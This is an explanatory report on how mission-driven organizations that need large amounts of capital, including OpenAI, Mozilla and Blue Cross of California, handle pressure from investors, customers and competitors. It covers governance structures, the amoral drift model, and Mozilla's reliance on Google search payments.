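# Mission-driven organizations in capital-intensive industries as precedents for AI labs

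## Why a mission and a large need for capital pull against each other

A mission-driven organization, such as a charity hospital or a cooperative that brings electricity to farms, exists to serve a public purpose rather than to enrich its owners. Most operate on modest sums. A few work in fields where doing the job at all costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and they must raise that money from people who may not care about the purpose. Several artificial intelligence (AI) labs are now in that position, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

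OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, describes the problem. The founders set OpenAI up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most paid work better than people) benefits all of humanity. They expected donations to cover the cost. Then researchers found that progress depended above all on computing power, or "compute". By 2018 the board had concluded that donations could not pay for enough of it, or match the salaries that commercial rivals offered engineers. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

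The lawyers were answering a petition from nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders who wanted the state to protect OpenAI's assets for charity, so they had a strong reason to make the change look unavoidable. The figures mostly support their case. In December 2024 OpenAI said it had received $137 million in cash donations, plus at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts. OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions on compute, staff and supercomputers. In October 2019 the chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019), who reported the remark, noted that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion a year. Still, the gap came from missing donations as well as rising costs. The founding donors had pledged $1 billion, according to Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*,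 and OpenAI received less than a seventh of that in cash.

Economists usually call an industry capital-intensive when it needs a lot of physical plant, such as refineries or telephone lines, but engineers' pay should count too. An organization that needs several hundred specialists to build a working product must pay them before it earns anything, and it pays them about the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Data center costs follow the same pattern. So a browser maker with hardly any machinery can have to look for funders just as a telephone company does.

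### Who decides and who collects

A nonprofit may make a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to the people who control it, a rule lawyers call the *non-distribution constraint*. A nonprofit theater, for example, can spend its surplus on a new roof but cannot share it out among its directors. The rule gives donors some reason to trust the organization. It also prevents a nonprofit from raising large sums in the usual way, by selling shares, because a share is a claim on profits. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) gives this as one of two main reasons why nonprofits set up for-profit subsidiaries. The other is that doing a lot of ordinary business can endanger the parent's tax exemption.

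The owner of a business normally has two kinds of rights. *Control rights* are the powers to appoint directors, change the charter or sell the organization. *Cash-flow rights* are the claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. If the sole owner of a café takes $50,000 from her brother in return for a third of the profits, he gains cash-flow rights but she keeps the control rights. The clothing company Patagonia has separated the two almost entirely. A trust charged with keeping the company to its environmental commitments has the votes, and a separate nonprofit collects the profits and spends them on conservation. *Dual-class shares* separate the two to varying degrees. If a founder keeps 10 shares with ten votes each and sells 90 shares with one vote each, she has a tenth of the cash-flow rights but a majority of the votes, 100 to 90.

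OpenAI's 2019 design also separated financial returns from control. Investors and employees received a claim on profits up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the for-profit arm, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also warned investors that the arm might never make a profit. Even so, the arm still had *outside investors*, meaning people with a financial stake in a mission-driven business and no duty of their own to serve its mission.

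A company can also build a purpose into its legal form. Directors of a *public benefit corporation* (PBC) must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, and both OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic now take this form. The duty is hard to enforce. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that judges leave the balancing to the directors and that the people meant to benefit cannot sue. In an *enterprise foundation* (also called an industrial foundation), a form common in Denmark, a nonprofit controls an operating company, as the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg.

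A nonprofit's *charitable assets* are whatever it holds for its public purpose, and the law requires them to stay devoted to such a purpose. This requirement matters most in a *conversion*, when a nonprofit's business becomes a for-profit company. If a nonprofit hospital converts, its value must still go to charity in some form, perhaps as a new foundation that pays for clinics. People can disagree about what counts as a conversion. The petitioners compared OpenAI's plans to the conversions of nonprofit health providers in the 1990s. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison, arguing that the nonprofit would still control the new PBC.

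### What each supplier of money can demand

| Source of money | What the supplier can demand | What the supplier can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | A say in how the organization spends the gift, if the donor gets it in writing | To stop giving, or to sue |
| Retained profit | Customers want only a product worth its price | Customers can go elsewhere |
| One large customer | Terms that suit its own business | Not to renew the contract |
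| Debt | Interest, and repayment on a fixed date | To seize property or force a bankruptcy |
| Shares | Part of the profit, and usually votes | To replace the directors, sell to a bidder, or stay out of the next round |
| Monopoly prices | The regulator wants proof that costs are justified | To cut the permitted price or let competitors in |
| Public money | Service to the people the law names, with accounts to show it | To end the program after an election |

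Retained profit leaves an organization freest, but it can't fund one that must spend heavily before it has anything to sell. Donations seem to put little pressure on a mission, but donors may also have little means of enforcing it. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued over its shift toward profit. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI Lawsuit*, Musk had no gift agreement restricting the money. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. Down To Earth noted that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

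A large customer can influence an organization without having any legal rights over it. *Customer concentration*, the share of revenue that comes from the largest customer, measures how exposed the organization is. A bakery that sells 80 percent of its bread to one supermarket will think hard before annoying it, even if the supermarket owns no shares in the bakery. Monopoly prices can fund a mission through *rate regulation*, in which a public authority sets a monopoly's prices so that it recovers approved costs plus a permitted return. If the authority accepts a water company's laboratory as a proper cost, every household pays a little towards it on the water bill, and the laboratory has to satisfy the regulator rather than investors.

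AI labs sell equity, which gives investors a direct interest in profit, because they have few other ways to raise money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that startups have little cash and that banks rarely lend to firms whose prospects are so uncertain. Such firms can instead offer a claim on future profits, which they use to pay staff and suppliers as well as investors. Investors can press a lab to change without having control rights, often by threatening to withhold the next round of funding. Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI as saying that, at the scale it now needed, investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI's lawyers wrote that some investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest made their money conditional on a change. Lovely reported that investors in a $6.6 billion round in October 2024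 could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years.

### Amoral drift

*Mission drift* is a lasting shift in what an organization does, away from its stated public purpose and towards income or growth. A lender to the poor that gradually moves to better-off borrowers has drifted, even if its stated mission stays the same. The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a public company, one whose shares anyone can buy, can drift even when most of its owners are decent people.

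In their model, a shareholder will give up some money to prevent harm, but only when she feels responsible for the decision. Suppose a company has a million shareholders with one share each. It earns $100 a share if run cleanly and $150 if run dirtily, but running it dirtily does $60 a share of damage to other people. The dirty company is therefore worth $90 a share to society, $10 less than the clean one. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 and 1, so in a vote she prefers the clean company if 100 is more than 150 − 60λ, which holds when λ is above five-sixths. Suppose most shareholders have a λ of 0.9. The dirty company is then worth only $96 a share to each of them, so they vote for the clean one.

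Now a bidder who cares only for money offers $120 for every share, whether or not the bid succeeds. The bidder adds that, with more than half the shares in hand, the remaining holders will have to sell at $110. (The profits and the damage are Hart and Zingales's own figures; the two bid prices are chosen to fit their argument.)

| | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| She sells | $120, and she can buy back in at $100 | $120 |
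| She holds on | A share worth $100 | $110 |

Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if run cleanly and $150 if run dirtily, and a bidder who plans to run it dirtily offers $120. A shareholder makes more money by selling, whether or not the bid succeeds. Her single share has almost no chance of deciding the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for it and her conscience doesn't affect her choice. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds, although the same people would have voted it down. The bidder gains $30 a share. Directors who expect such a bid have a reason to run the company dirtily themselves. There is no matching pressure in the other direction, because a buyer who wanted to clean up the company would have to pay $150 a share for something worth $100 once clean. Hart and Zingales call this one-way pressure "amoral drift".

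They concede that the takeover half of the theory fits the US of the past better than today's. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, have made it very hard to force out the last shareholders at a much lower price. Companies have also adopted "poison pills", defenses that in effect make a hostile bidder win a vote first, and shareholders can weigh moral concerns when they vote. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for steps that may lower a company's market value. But many directors and fund managers still believe the law obliges them to maximize profit. Hart and Zingales disagree, because a sole owner may tell directors to put something else first and they see no reason why a million owners may not.

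A founder who wants to stop the company from drifting from its mission can keep control through dual-class shares or leave a large block of stock to a foundation. Hart and Zingales doubt that writing a mission into the charter will do much, since courts seldom second-guess directors. They prefer to let shareholders vote on questions about the mission.

If a clean company loses its market to a dirty rival, the damage happens anyway, so perhaps the clean company should do a smaller amount of harm itself. OpenAI's lawyers make a similar argument when they warn that, unless OpenAI gets more capital, firms with no charitable commitment would overtake it. The argument may be right, but an organization can also use it to excuse almost any step towards income, so its later conduct is better evidence of its commitment to the mission than the reasons it gives.

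AI labs raised their first billions as private companies, so they were not exposed to hostile takeovers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* instead attributes the pressure on them to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold equity and whom the lab cannot do without. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft, which supplied both money and compute, offered them all jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal soon left the board. The following February, employees could sell equity at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's lawyers insist that the staff acted out of devotion to the mission and that there is no evidence otherwise. The chapter acknowledges that its account is partly speculation, and motives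 are hard to prove either way. The leverage is easier to see, because the board could not run the lab without its staff or Microsoft's servers.

### Two reasons for a nonprofit to own a business

Nonprofit control ought to be a strong defense against these pressures, and Eldar and Ørberg ask when it is. They start with why the nonprofit owns the business. In the "income-generating" model, the nonprofit owns a company for its income. The Newman's Own Foundation, for example, owns a food company and gives the profits to causes such as children's health, and the food itself does not need to have a social benefit. In the "socially oriented" model, the nonprofit owns a company to direct its conduct. Greyston Bakery, in the United States, hires people without interviews or background checks, and its nonprofit parent owns it for that reason. Eldar and Ørberg allow that a company such as Patagonia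 can fit both models.

An income-generating business fails its mission when the money never reaches the charity. In Denmark, a government survey found that 64.4 percent of enterprise foundations paid out nothing in 1982. Lawmakers can deal with this fairly well because payments are easy to count, and Danish foundations must now make reasonable distributions. A socially oriented business fails its mission when it keeps making money but stops serving its social purpose. Regulators can't detect this as they would a missing payment, because "responsible development of AI" can't be counted the way dividends can.

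Eldar and Ørberg think outside investors make this worse. Investors who share a business with an income-generating nonprofit want profit, as the nonprofit does, and the two will disagree mainly about when to take it, but a socially oriented nonprofit has different goals from its investors. Those investors can gain influence by making large gifts to the parent or by supplying capital the business cannot replace. Eldar and Ørberg's main evidence is November 2023, when Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and, by their account, prevailed anyway. They conclude that the law should focus less on powerful donors and more on investors. OpenAI's lawyers deny that Microsoft ever controlled it, and a single contested episode cannot show how often investors prevail. If the reasoning is right, a nonprofit that steers a business should keep its mission longer where nobody else holds a stake, which can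 be tested in other industries.

### Four questions for every case

To test whether a mission conflicts with a large need for capital, we can ask the same questions about a bank, a browser maker and a drug company. OpenAI's 2019 arrangement illustrates the answers.

1. *Who supplied the money, and on what terms?* Investors did, for a share of profits up to a cap. Employees took part of their pay on similar terms.
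2. *Who could change the mission?* On paper, only the nonprofit's board.
3. *What measurable sign shows whether the mission held?* This is the hardest to answer well. Fortune (2026) found in tax filings that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. That looks like a charity giving up its work, but most of the staff had moved to the for-profit arm, where OpenAI said their day-to-day work was unchanged. A better sign counts something the mission promised, such as how poor a lender's borrowers are.
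4. *What event forced a change?* In 2019 it was the price of compute. Five years later it was the repayment clause in the $6.6 billion round.

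## Mozilla: a nonprofit that lives on payments from Google

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, is close to a pure case of a nonprofit directing a business in which nobody else holds a stake. A community of programmers, led by former engineers of the early browser company Netscape, set up the Mozilla Foundation in 2003. A year later the foundation released Firefox as an alternative to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which then had a monopoly in the American browser market. Firefox is open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and change its code. Mozilla's *Summary Portfolio Strategy* (2025) gives the foundation's purpose as to "guard the open nature of the internet", and the foundation declared the same purpose to the US tax authority.

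In 2005 the foundation created the Mozilla Corporation to handle the commercial side of Firefox. The foundation owns all of it, as Mozilla (2025) told a federal court in Washington, so it holds all the control and cash-flow rights. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's example would have no other shareholders to buy from. Mozilla fits both of Eldar and Ørberg's models, because the foundation owns the company to shape a product and also takes income from it.

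In 2023, according to Mozilla, the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and its sister businesses, and $7.8 million in donations and grants. It spent $26 million on fellowships, campaigns and research. The group as a whole spent $496 million that year, so Mozilla does most of its work for its mission through Firefox.

### What Google pays for

Firefox sends searches typed into its address bar to the search engine Mozilla has set as the default. When a user clicks an advertisement on the results page, the advertiser pays the search engine, which passes part of the money to Mozilla. Mozilla's accounts list this income as royalties. Users can pick another engine in the settings, but according to the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search*, most never do, so the default position is worth buying.

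Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand Firefox searches bring in $30 of advertising revenue and Mozilla's contract gives it a fifth of that, or $6. Ten billion searches a year would then earn Mozilla $60 million. If half its users left, that income would halve unless advertisers paid more or Mozilla negotiated a bigger share. Mozilla therefore needs many users and a healthy market for search advertising, and neither has much to do with an open internet.

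Google was Firefox's default search engine from 2004 to 2014. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder and former chief executive of Mozilla, testified that Google was well ahead of other search engines and also the most willing to accept Mozilla's conditions, which were that the deal not be exclusive and that users be free to change the default. Firefox also came with several other search engines installed. In 2006 the corporation took in $66.8 million, 85 percent of it from Google, and spent only $19.8 million, according to the *Mozilla Corporation* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

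In November 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox for American users. Mozilla said it still considered Google the better search engine but switched to encourage competition. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified that users disliked Yahoo "almost immediately". They complained, then many changed the default, and eventually some abandoned Firefox. When Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, Mozilla ended the contract and went back to Google. Search traffic and revenue rose again.

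Mozilla now cites this episode as proof that its users want Google. It is the best evidence Mozilla has, but Firefox was already losing market share to other browsers before 2014, which may explain part of the result. The episode also shows that depending on one large customer is much less dangerous when another is available, a point Mozilla has less reason to stress. Mozilla could leave its largest customer in 2014 because another buyer had made an acceptable offer.

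### Steady royalties and a shrinking browser

Firefox's share of the American desktop market peaked at 32 percent, by Mozilla's figures. Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral* puts its worldwide share near 30 percent in 2009 and between 2.5 and 6 percent now, depending on the source. Mozilla told the court in May 2025 that Firefox had over 200 million monthly users worldwide, but its strategy, dated June 2025, gives 145 million.

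Mozilla's royalties did not fall in proportion to Firefox's market share. The Mozilla Foundation's audited accounts, which include its companies, show royalties of $527.6 million in 2021 and $498.2 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is between $2.50 and $3.40 per monthly user, depending on which user count is right. Mozilla does not publish its contract with Google, so outsiders can't tell how much higher advertising prices and better contract terms each helped sustain the royalties.

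The table compares Mozilla's royalties with its expenses. The expenses for 2022 and 2023 come from gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024), and the other figures come from the audited accounts. The last column shows net assets divided by that year's expenses.

| Year | Royalties | Expenses | Royalties as a share of expenses | Net assets | Years of spending in reserve |
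|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $510.4 million | $425 million | 120% | $1,197.8 million | 2.8 |
| 2023 | $494.9 million | $496 million | 100% | $1,336.0 million | 2.7 |
| 2024 | $498.2 million | $588.2 million | 85% | $1,405.5 million | 2.4 |

In two years Mozilla went from saving part of its search revenue to spending more than it earned from search. Royalties made up 73 percent of its $680.4 million in total revenue in 2024, and income from other sources, including investments, covered the rest of its expenses. Pay accounted for $417.0 million, or 71 percent of expenses.

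Google accounted for between 63 and 73 percent of Mozilla's $680.4 million in total revenue in 2024. If Google supplied 86 percent of the royalties, it paid about $428 million. If it supplied nearly all of them, it paid close to $498 million. Press reports often give Google's share as about 86 percent of Mozilla's revenue, but that percentage measures customer concentration, and its base is a smaller total that leaves out investment income. Applied to total revenue, it would give $585 million, which is more than all the royalties together.

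Two other figures of about 85 percent are easily confused with this one. In its strategy, Mozilla wrote that it depends on search, from any provider, for about 85 percent of revenue, though elsewhere in the same document it puts the figure at 80 percent for the whole group. In court, it said that a ban on Google's payments would remove about 85 percent of its U.S. revenue.

The reserve gives Mozilla some independence. With no income, it could keep up its 2024 spending for about 2.4 years. If it lost only the royalties, it could last about 3.5 years, though investment income would shrink as it spent the reserve. It could not live on the reserve indefinitely, because spending 4 percent a year, a cautious rate for an endowment, would provide $56 million, less than a tenth of its 2024 expenses.

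So Mozilla has tried to find other customers by selling subscriptions and its own advertising, but income from the two fell from $75.7 million in 2022 to $64.8 million in 2023, according to its accounts. gHacks pointed out that this income was supposed to replace falling royalties. Mozilla put its 2025 revenue from sources other than search at about $90 million, excluding investment returns, and wants it to grow by 20 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach about $156 million in 2028 and match the 2024 royalties in about 2034.

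### Whether the money changed Firefox

Google sells advertising, and much online advertising relies on tracking people from one website to another, so Google's influence on Mozilla is most likely to show in Firefox's tracking settings. A third-party cookie is a small file stored in a visitor's browser by a company other than the website's owner, often an advertising firm. A firm with a presence on thousands of sites can use these cookies to recognize a visitor on each one and record where that person goes. In 2013 Mozilla planned to have Firefox block third-party cookies by default, but it held the change back after advertisers objected. Firefox did not start blocking trackers' cookies by default until 2019.

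Six years is a long delay for an organization that calls privacy "fundamental to a healthy internet", and Google was paying Mozilla for part of that time. But between late 2014 and 2017, Yahoo was paying to be Firefox's default search engine in the United States, and Mozilla did not make the change then. It made the change two years after Google's payments resumed. The comparison is imperfect because Yahoo also sold advertising, but it is evidence against the idea that Google's contract held Mozilla back.

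Firefox has also ended up stricter on tracking than Chrome. In 2025 Google reversed its plan to block third-party cookies in Chrome. Shopifreaks' *Public Knowledge asks the appeals court to force a Chrome divestiture* (2026) reports that the campaign group Public Knowledge raised this reversal in its court filing. When Apple adopted a policy against tracking in its browser, it publicly thanked Mozilla for the inspiration. These are the strongest reasons to think that Mozilla kept its independence where Google had something to lose.

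There is also some evidence on the other side, though less of it. Mozilla offers a tool, Facebook Container, that makes it harder for Facebook's owner to track people, but the list of protections Mozilla gave the court includes nothing aimed at Google by name. Having Google as the default search engine is also a compromise, since a browser that puts privacy first might be expected to choose one that collects little about its users. Mozilla says that users prefer Google, and it has also said that Google offers the best rates. Because both reasons favor Google, outsiders can't tell how much each one counts.

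In 2014 Mozilla agreed to support copy protection in Firefox, using software that stops people from copying films and that users cannot inspect or change. This conflicted with the project's open-source principles, and many supporters objected. Mozilla's reason was that people would otherwise have to leave Firefox to watch services such as Netflix. Google's contract did not require the change, but Mozilla loses royalty income when users leave, so it also has a financial reason to make such compromises.

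Mozilla's conduct changed most clearly when it tried to depend less on Google. In 2024 it bought Anonym, a company that measures whether online advertisements work and promises to do so without exposing individuals' data. The purchase was odd for a browser maker that had spent years protecting people from advertisers, but understandable for an organization with few other customers. Mozilla told the court that its commitment to privacy limits which advertising it can sell and how much it can earn. It also said it could not copy another independent browser that the government had held up as a model, because that browser's maker doesn't have Mozilla's reputation for protecting privacy. If this is right, Mozilla has so far turned down some money for the sake of its mission, and it will face the same choice more often as advertising becomes a larger part of its income.

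In November 2024 the foundation cut 30 percent of its staff (Parsers VC, *Mozilla's Financial Landscape*), including the people who campaigned on technology policy. The corporation had laid off about 60 people earlier that year (Fortune, 2024). Mozilla had money to spend, since its expenses rose by $92 million in 2024 and its net assets grew. Mozilla wrote in its strategy that much of the foundation's work had concentrated on the "downsides and risks of technology" and that it needed to shift resources towards building AI that serves the public. A charity may reasonably prefer building to campaigning, but the change moves Mozilla away from criticizing the industry that pays for it, and the strategy presents it alongside a search for new revenue.

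Mozilla is now looking for other income largely in AI. It expects people to turn from search engines to chatbots, which would shrink the advertising market that funds its royalties. By 2028 it wants each of its operating organizations to have at least one main AI product that advances its principles. In 2025, 40 percent had one. Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Mozilla promoted the head of Firefox, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, to chief executive to position it as an independent, private alternative to the large technology companies. Firefox already has an AI sidebar and translates web pages on the user's own computer. The translation feature suits the mission well because the text need not go to anyone else. Mozilla's leaders see a role for it as a counterweight to firms such as OpenAI, and they also need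 new products to sell.

The evidence of mission drift is therefore mixed. Google's payments seem to have had little effect on the privacy settings. Mozilla's wish to stop relying on that money has changed it more, leading it into advertising and away from advocacy.

### The case against Google

In 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google for using payments like the ones it makes to Mozilla to protect its position in search. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. The government then asked for remedies that included the sale of Chrome and a ten-year ban on paying anyone to distribute Google's search engine or its AI products.

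The ban would have hit Mozilla harder than the companies it was aimed at. Muhlheim, testifying for Google in May 2025, said that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of Mozilla's revenue. He called the ban an "existential threat" and the prospect of it "very frightening". In a friend-of-the-court brief that formally supported neither side, Mozilla asked Mehta to exempt browser makers that don't own an operating system or sell devices. Google's contracts with all such companies accounted for 2.3 percent of its American search traffic. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, had calculated that applying the ban to those companies would move only 0.6 percent of Google's market share to a rival.

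If Google's payments were banned, Mozilla could sell Firefox's default search position to Microsoft, whose search engine, Bing, is less popular. Mozilla had studied that option for five months and expected its search revenue to fall sharply. It added that Microsoft would probably pay less if it no longer had to outbid Google. In an invented example, a thousand Firefox searches are worth $10 to Google and $6 to Microsoft. While both can bid, Google has to offer more than $6 to be sure of winning. Without Google, Microsoft only has to beat the next search engine's offer, which might be $2.

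Mehta asked the government's lawyers whether it was acceptable "to fix one market at the risk of harming others", according to The Verge Today's *Should Firefox die to punish Google?* In September 2025 he declined to ban the payments or force Google to sell Chrome. For six years, his order forbids Google to make exclusive distribution agreements, and it requires Google to share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay Apple, Mozilla and others for a place in their products.

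He gave two reasons that bear on Mozilla, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026). Distributors might keep Google as the default for nothing, and Google would then have the same position without paying for it. Or, to keep some income, they might sign up with a search engine he considered worse. The first possibility is more awkward for supporters of a ban, because the ban would take money from the companies that receive the payments and leave it with the company that broke the law.

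The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, though Google did not yet have to hand over data because the details were unsettled. In May it asked the appeals court in Washington to throw out the whole ruling. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) quotes Google's claim that it won "fair and square". Mozilla's history helps Google's case. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's argument that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most.

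In late July the Justice Department defended the ruling and appealed against the refusal to ban payments. Its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues that Mehta never properly decided whether competition could recover without a ban, and that he wrongly put other considerations, including harm to partners such as Mozilla, ahead of restoring it. The French technology site Clubic explains in *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus* that the department relies on an earlier case involving the chemical company du Pont, in which the courts put restoring competition before side effects on other markets. The department also argues that AI products are a new threat to Google, and that a late ban would give Google time to use its monopoly profits against them.

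Other groups took the government's side. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) argued that Mehta had left in place the mechanism his first ruling condemned. The Open Markets Institute said that a monopoly isn't fixed if the monopolist can keep "writing the same checks that built it". The states warned that Google could still use the proceeds of its past conduct to buy future defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

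In August 2026, Mozilla filed another friend-of-the-court brief, warning that without the payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" (quoted in MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns*, 2026). Mozilla thinks the 2025 remedies already give rivals a fair chance, according to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026). It again took no position on the rest of the case.

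Both the government and Google wanted a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reported on 23 November that the court had instead scheduled oral arguments for January 2027. Google may keep paying until the court rules. Even a complete victory for the Justice Department would not stop the payments at once, because the department has asked the court to send the question back to Mehta for a new decision.

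### Why Mozilla defends a monopolist's payments

Mozilla began as a challenge to Microsoft's browser monopoly, and it now asks courts to let Google, which has a monopoly in search, keep paying it. Mozilla argues that ending the payments to protect competition in search could destroy competition in browsers. The argument rests on Gecko, Firefox's *browser engine*, the part of a browser that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. Only three engines matter much today, and Apple and Google own the other two. Web developers test their pages on the engines people use, so if Gecko disappeared, Apple and Google would have more power to decide how the web works, regardless of the official standards.

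The facts about Gecko are sound, and outside supporters of Mozilla's position, such as Open Web Advocacy, make the same point. The amounts also favor Mozilla. Clubic puts Google's payments to all its partners at more than $26 billion a year, and Mozilla receives less than 2 percent of that. A court could therefore grant the exemption for independent browsers that Mozilla requested in 2025 and still forbid nearly all of the spending. The Justice Department has not publicly explained how Gecko would be funded without that exemption.

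The claim that Mozilla would have to leave the market is harder to accept at face value. In May 2025 its lawyers described an existential threat, but its strategy, dated June, listed $1.3 billion in reserves as a strength that made it "unusually free to bet long-term". Both descriptions can be true, since the reserves would give Mozilla time to cut costs and find other income but would not replace $500 million a year. Without Google's money, Mozilla would probably become much smaller before it closed. Fortune noted that critics might also ask why two decades of payments had not produced a more distinctive browser, or why Mozilla couldn't make do with Bing.

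Mozilla and the government also disagree about whether Mozilla sold Google exclusivity. Mozilla insists that it never did, because Firefox has always included rival search engines. The Justice Department maintains that Google's browser agreements were exclusive, and Mehta's ruling supports that view. The dispute is over the default position, which only one search engine can hold at a time. Mozilla emphasizes that users are free to change the default, while the government considers whether they actually do.

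Mozilla need not have acted in bad faith. The same payments that helped Google keep its rivals out also paid for work that a charity could hardly have funded from donations. Mozilla developed Rust, a programming language that prevents many security flaws, and co-founded the group behind Let's Encrypt, which has issued billions of free certificates that let websites encrypt their traffic. Google got what it wanted without a seat on Mozilla's board or a vote on its plans, whereas a monopoly both owned and funded Bell Labs. Foundation ownership gave no protection on this point because, although the foundation could refuse any instruction from Google, it relied on Google's payments and could not easily want Google to lose.

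Mozilla's best argument in court is that independent browsers carry so little of Google's US traffic, 2.3 percent, that exempting them would barely affect competition in search. It is also Mozilla's most uncomfortable argument, because the same figure shows how far Firefox's influence over the open internet has shrunk while its royalties held steady. A browser engine shapes the web only when enough people use it for website builders to care.

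## Blue Cross of California: a nonprofit insurer becomes a company

Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, sold part of its business to the public in 1993 and became a for-profit company in 1996. In exchange for the conversion, two new charities received about $3 billion in cash and stock.

The Blue Cross plans began at Baylor University's hospital in Dallas, which was short of money. In 1929 the university hired Justin Ford Kimball, a former school superintendent, who offered the city's teachers 21 days of hospital care for $6 a year. More than 1,300 signed up. Hospitals elsewhere copied the idea, usually letting members choose among several hospitals. According to Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013), hospitals provided the initial capital for 22 of 39 early plans. The report advocates regulating the plans as charities, but government accounts of the early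 years agree with it on the main points.

Almost all the early plans used *community rating*, charging everyone the same price whatever their age, sex or job. In return, they received legal and tax privileges. Texas exempted its plan from insurance law in 1939 but capped its administrative spending at 15 percent of dues. The federal government exempted the plans from income tax as organizations that promoted social welfare. Blue Cross of California opened in 1937.

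### How the plans came to resemble their competitors

Community rating works only while healthy people stay. Suppose eight people each need $100 of care a year and two each need $600. Charging all ten people $200 covers the total cost. A commercial insurer that accepts only the healthy can charge them $130 each and still make money. If all eight leave, the nonprofit has to charge the other two $600 each, which is what they would have paid without insurance.

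Commercial insurers did much the same after the Second World War, and by the early 1950s they covered more people than the Blue plans. Some plans went on accepting everyone, by choice or because their state required it, while others adopted their competitors' methods, according to GAO's *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (1994). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, investigates for Congress.)

The California plan adopted its competitors' methods. For *Comparing Blue Cross and Blue Shield Plans With Commercial Insurers* (1986), GAO collected 129 cases of people with conditions such as cancer or diabetes whom six plans had insured, and asked five commercial insurers whether they would have accepted them. In a third of the cases, all five would have refused, so the plans were still covering people whom these insurers would not. But the California plan, which supplied 21 of the cases, screened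 the health of individual applicants under 65, excluded high-risk conditions from their coverage, and had no open enrollment period.

Blue Cross of California had therefore given up much of its original purpose seven years before it first sold shares. Competition for healthy customers caused the drift without any pressure from investors.

Congress ended the plans' federal tax exemption at the start of 1987. It left them a deduction equal to a quarter of their yearly claims and expenses, minus their surplus (what an insurer owns beyond what it owes). A plan with $1 billion of claims and expenses and a $150 million surplus could deduct $100 million. A plan with a large surplus got no deduction, so it had one less reason to remain a nonprofit.

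### Why an insurer wants capital

An insurer needs capital even though it has no refineries to build. It must hold a surplus large enough to pay claims in a year when more people fall ill than it expected. It also needs computer systems to process those claims, and they can cost far more than planned. GAO reported that Maryland's plan budgeted about $9 million for one system and later expected to pay $31 million. To grow quickly, an insurer has to buy other insurers. A nonprofit must pay for all of this from past profits or by borrowing, and one that is losing money has no profits to use and looks risky to lenders.

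Blue Cross of California lost $55 million in 1986 and sold its headquarters to offset further losses, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. Leonard Schaeffer, its chief executive, cut the staff from 6,500 to 3,825, and in 1991 the plan earned $159.7 million. Schaeffer later wrote that it still had "limited access to capital markets" and wanted to compete on the same terms as its rivals. There was reason to worry about those rivals, since enrollment in Blue plans nationally fell from 87 million in 1980 to 66 million by the mid-1990s, according to California Healthline's *Blue Cross/Blue Shield*.

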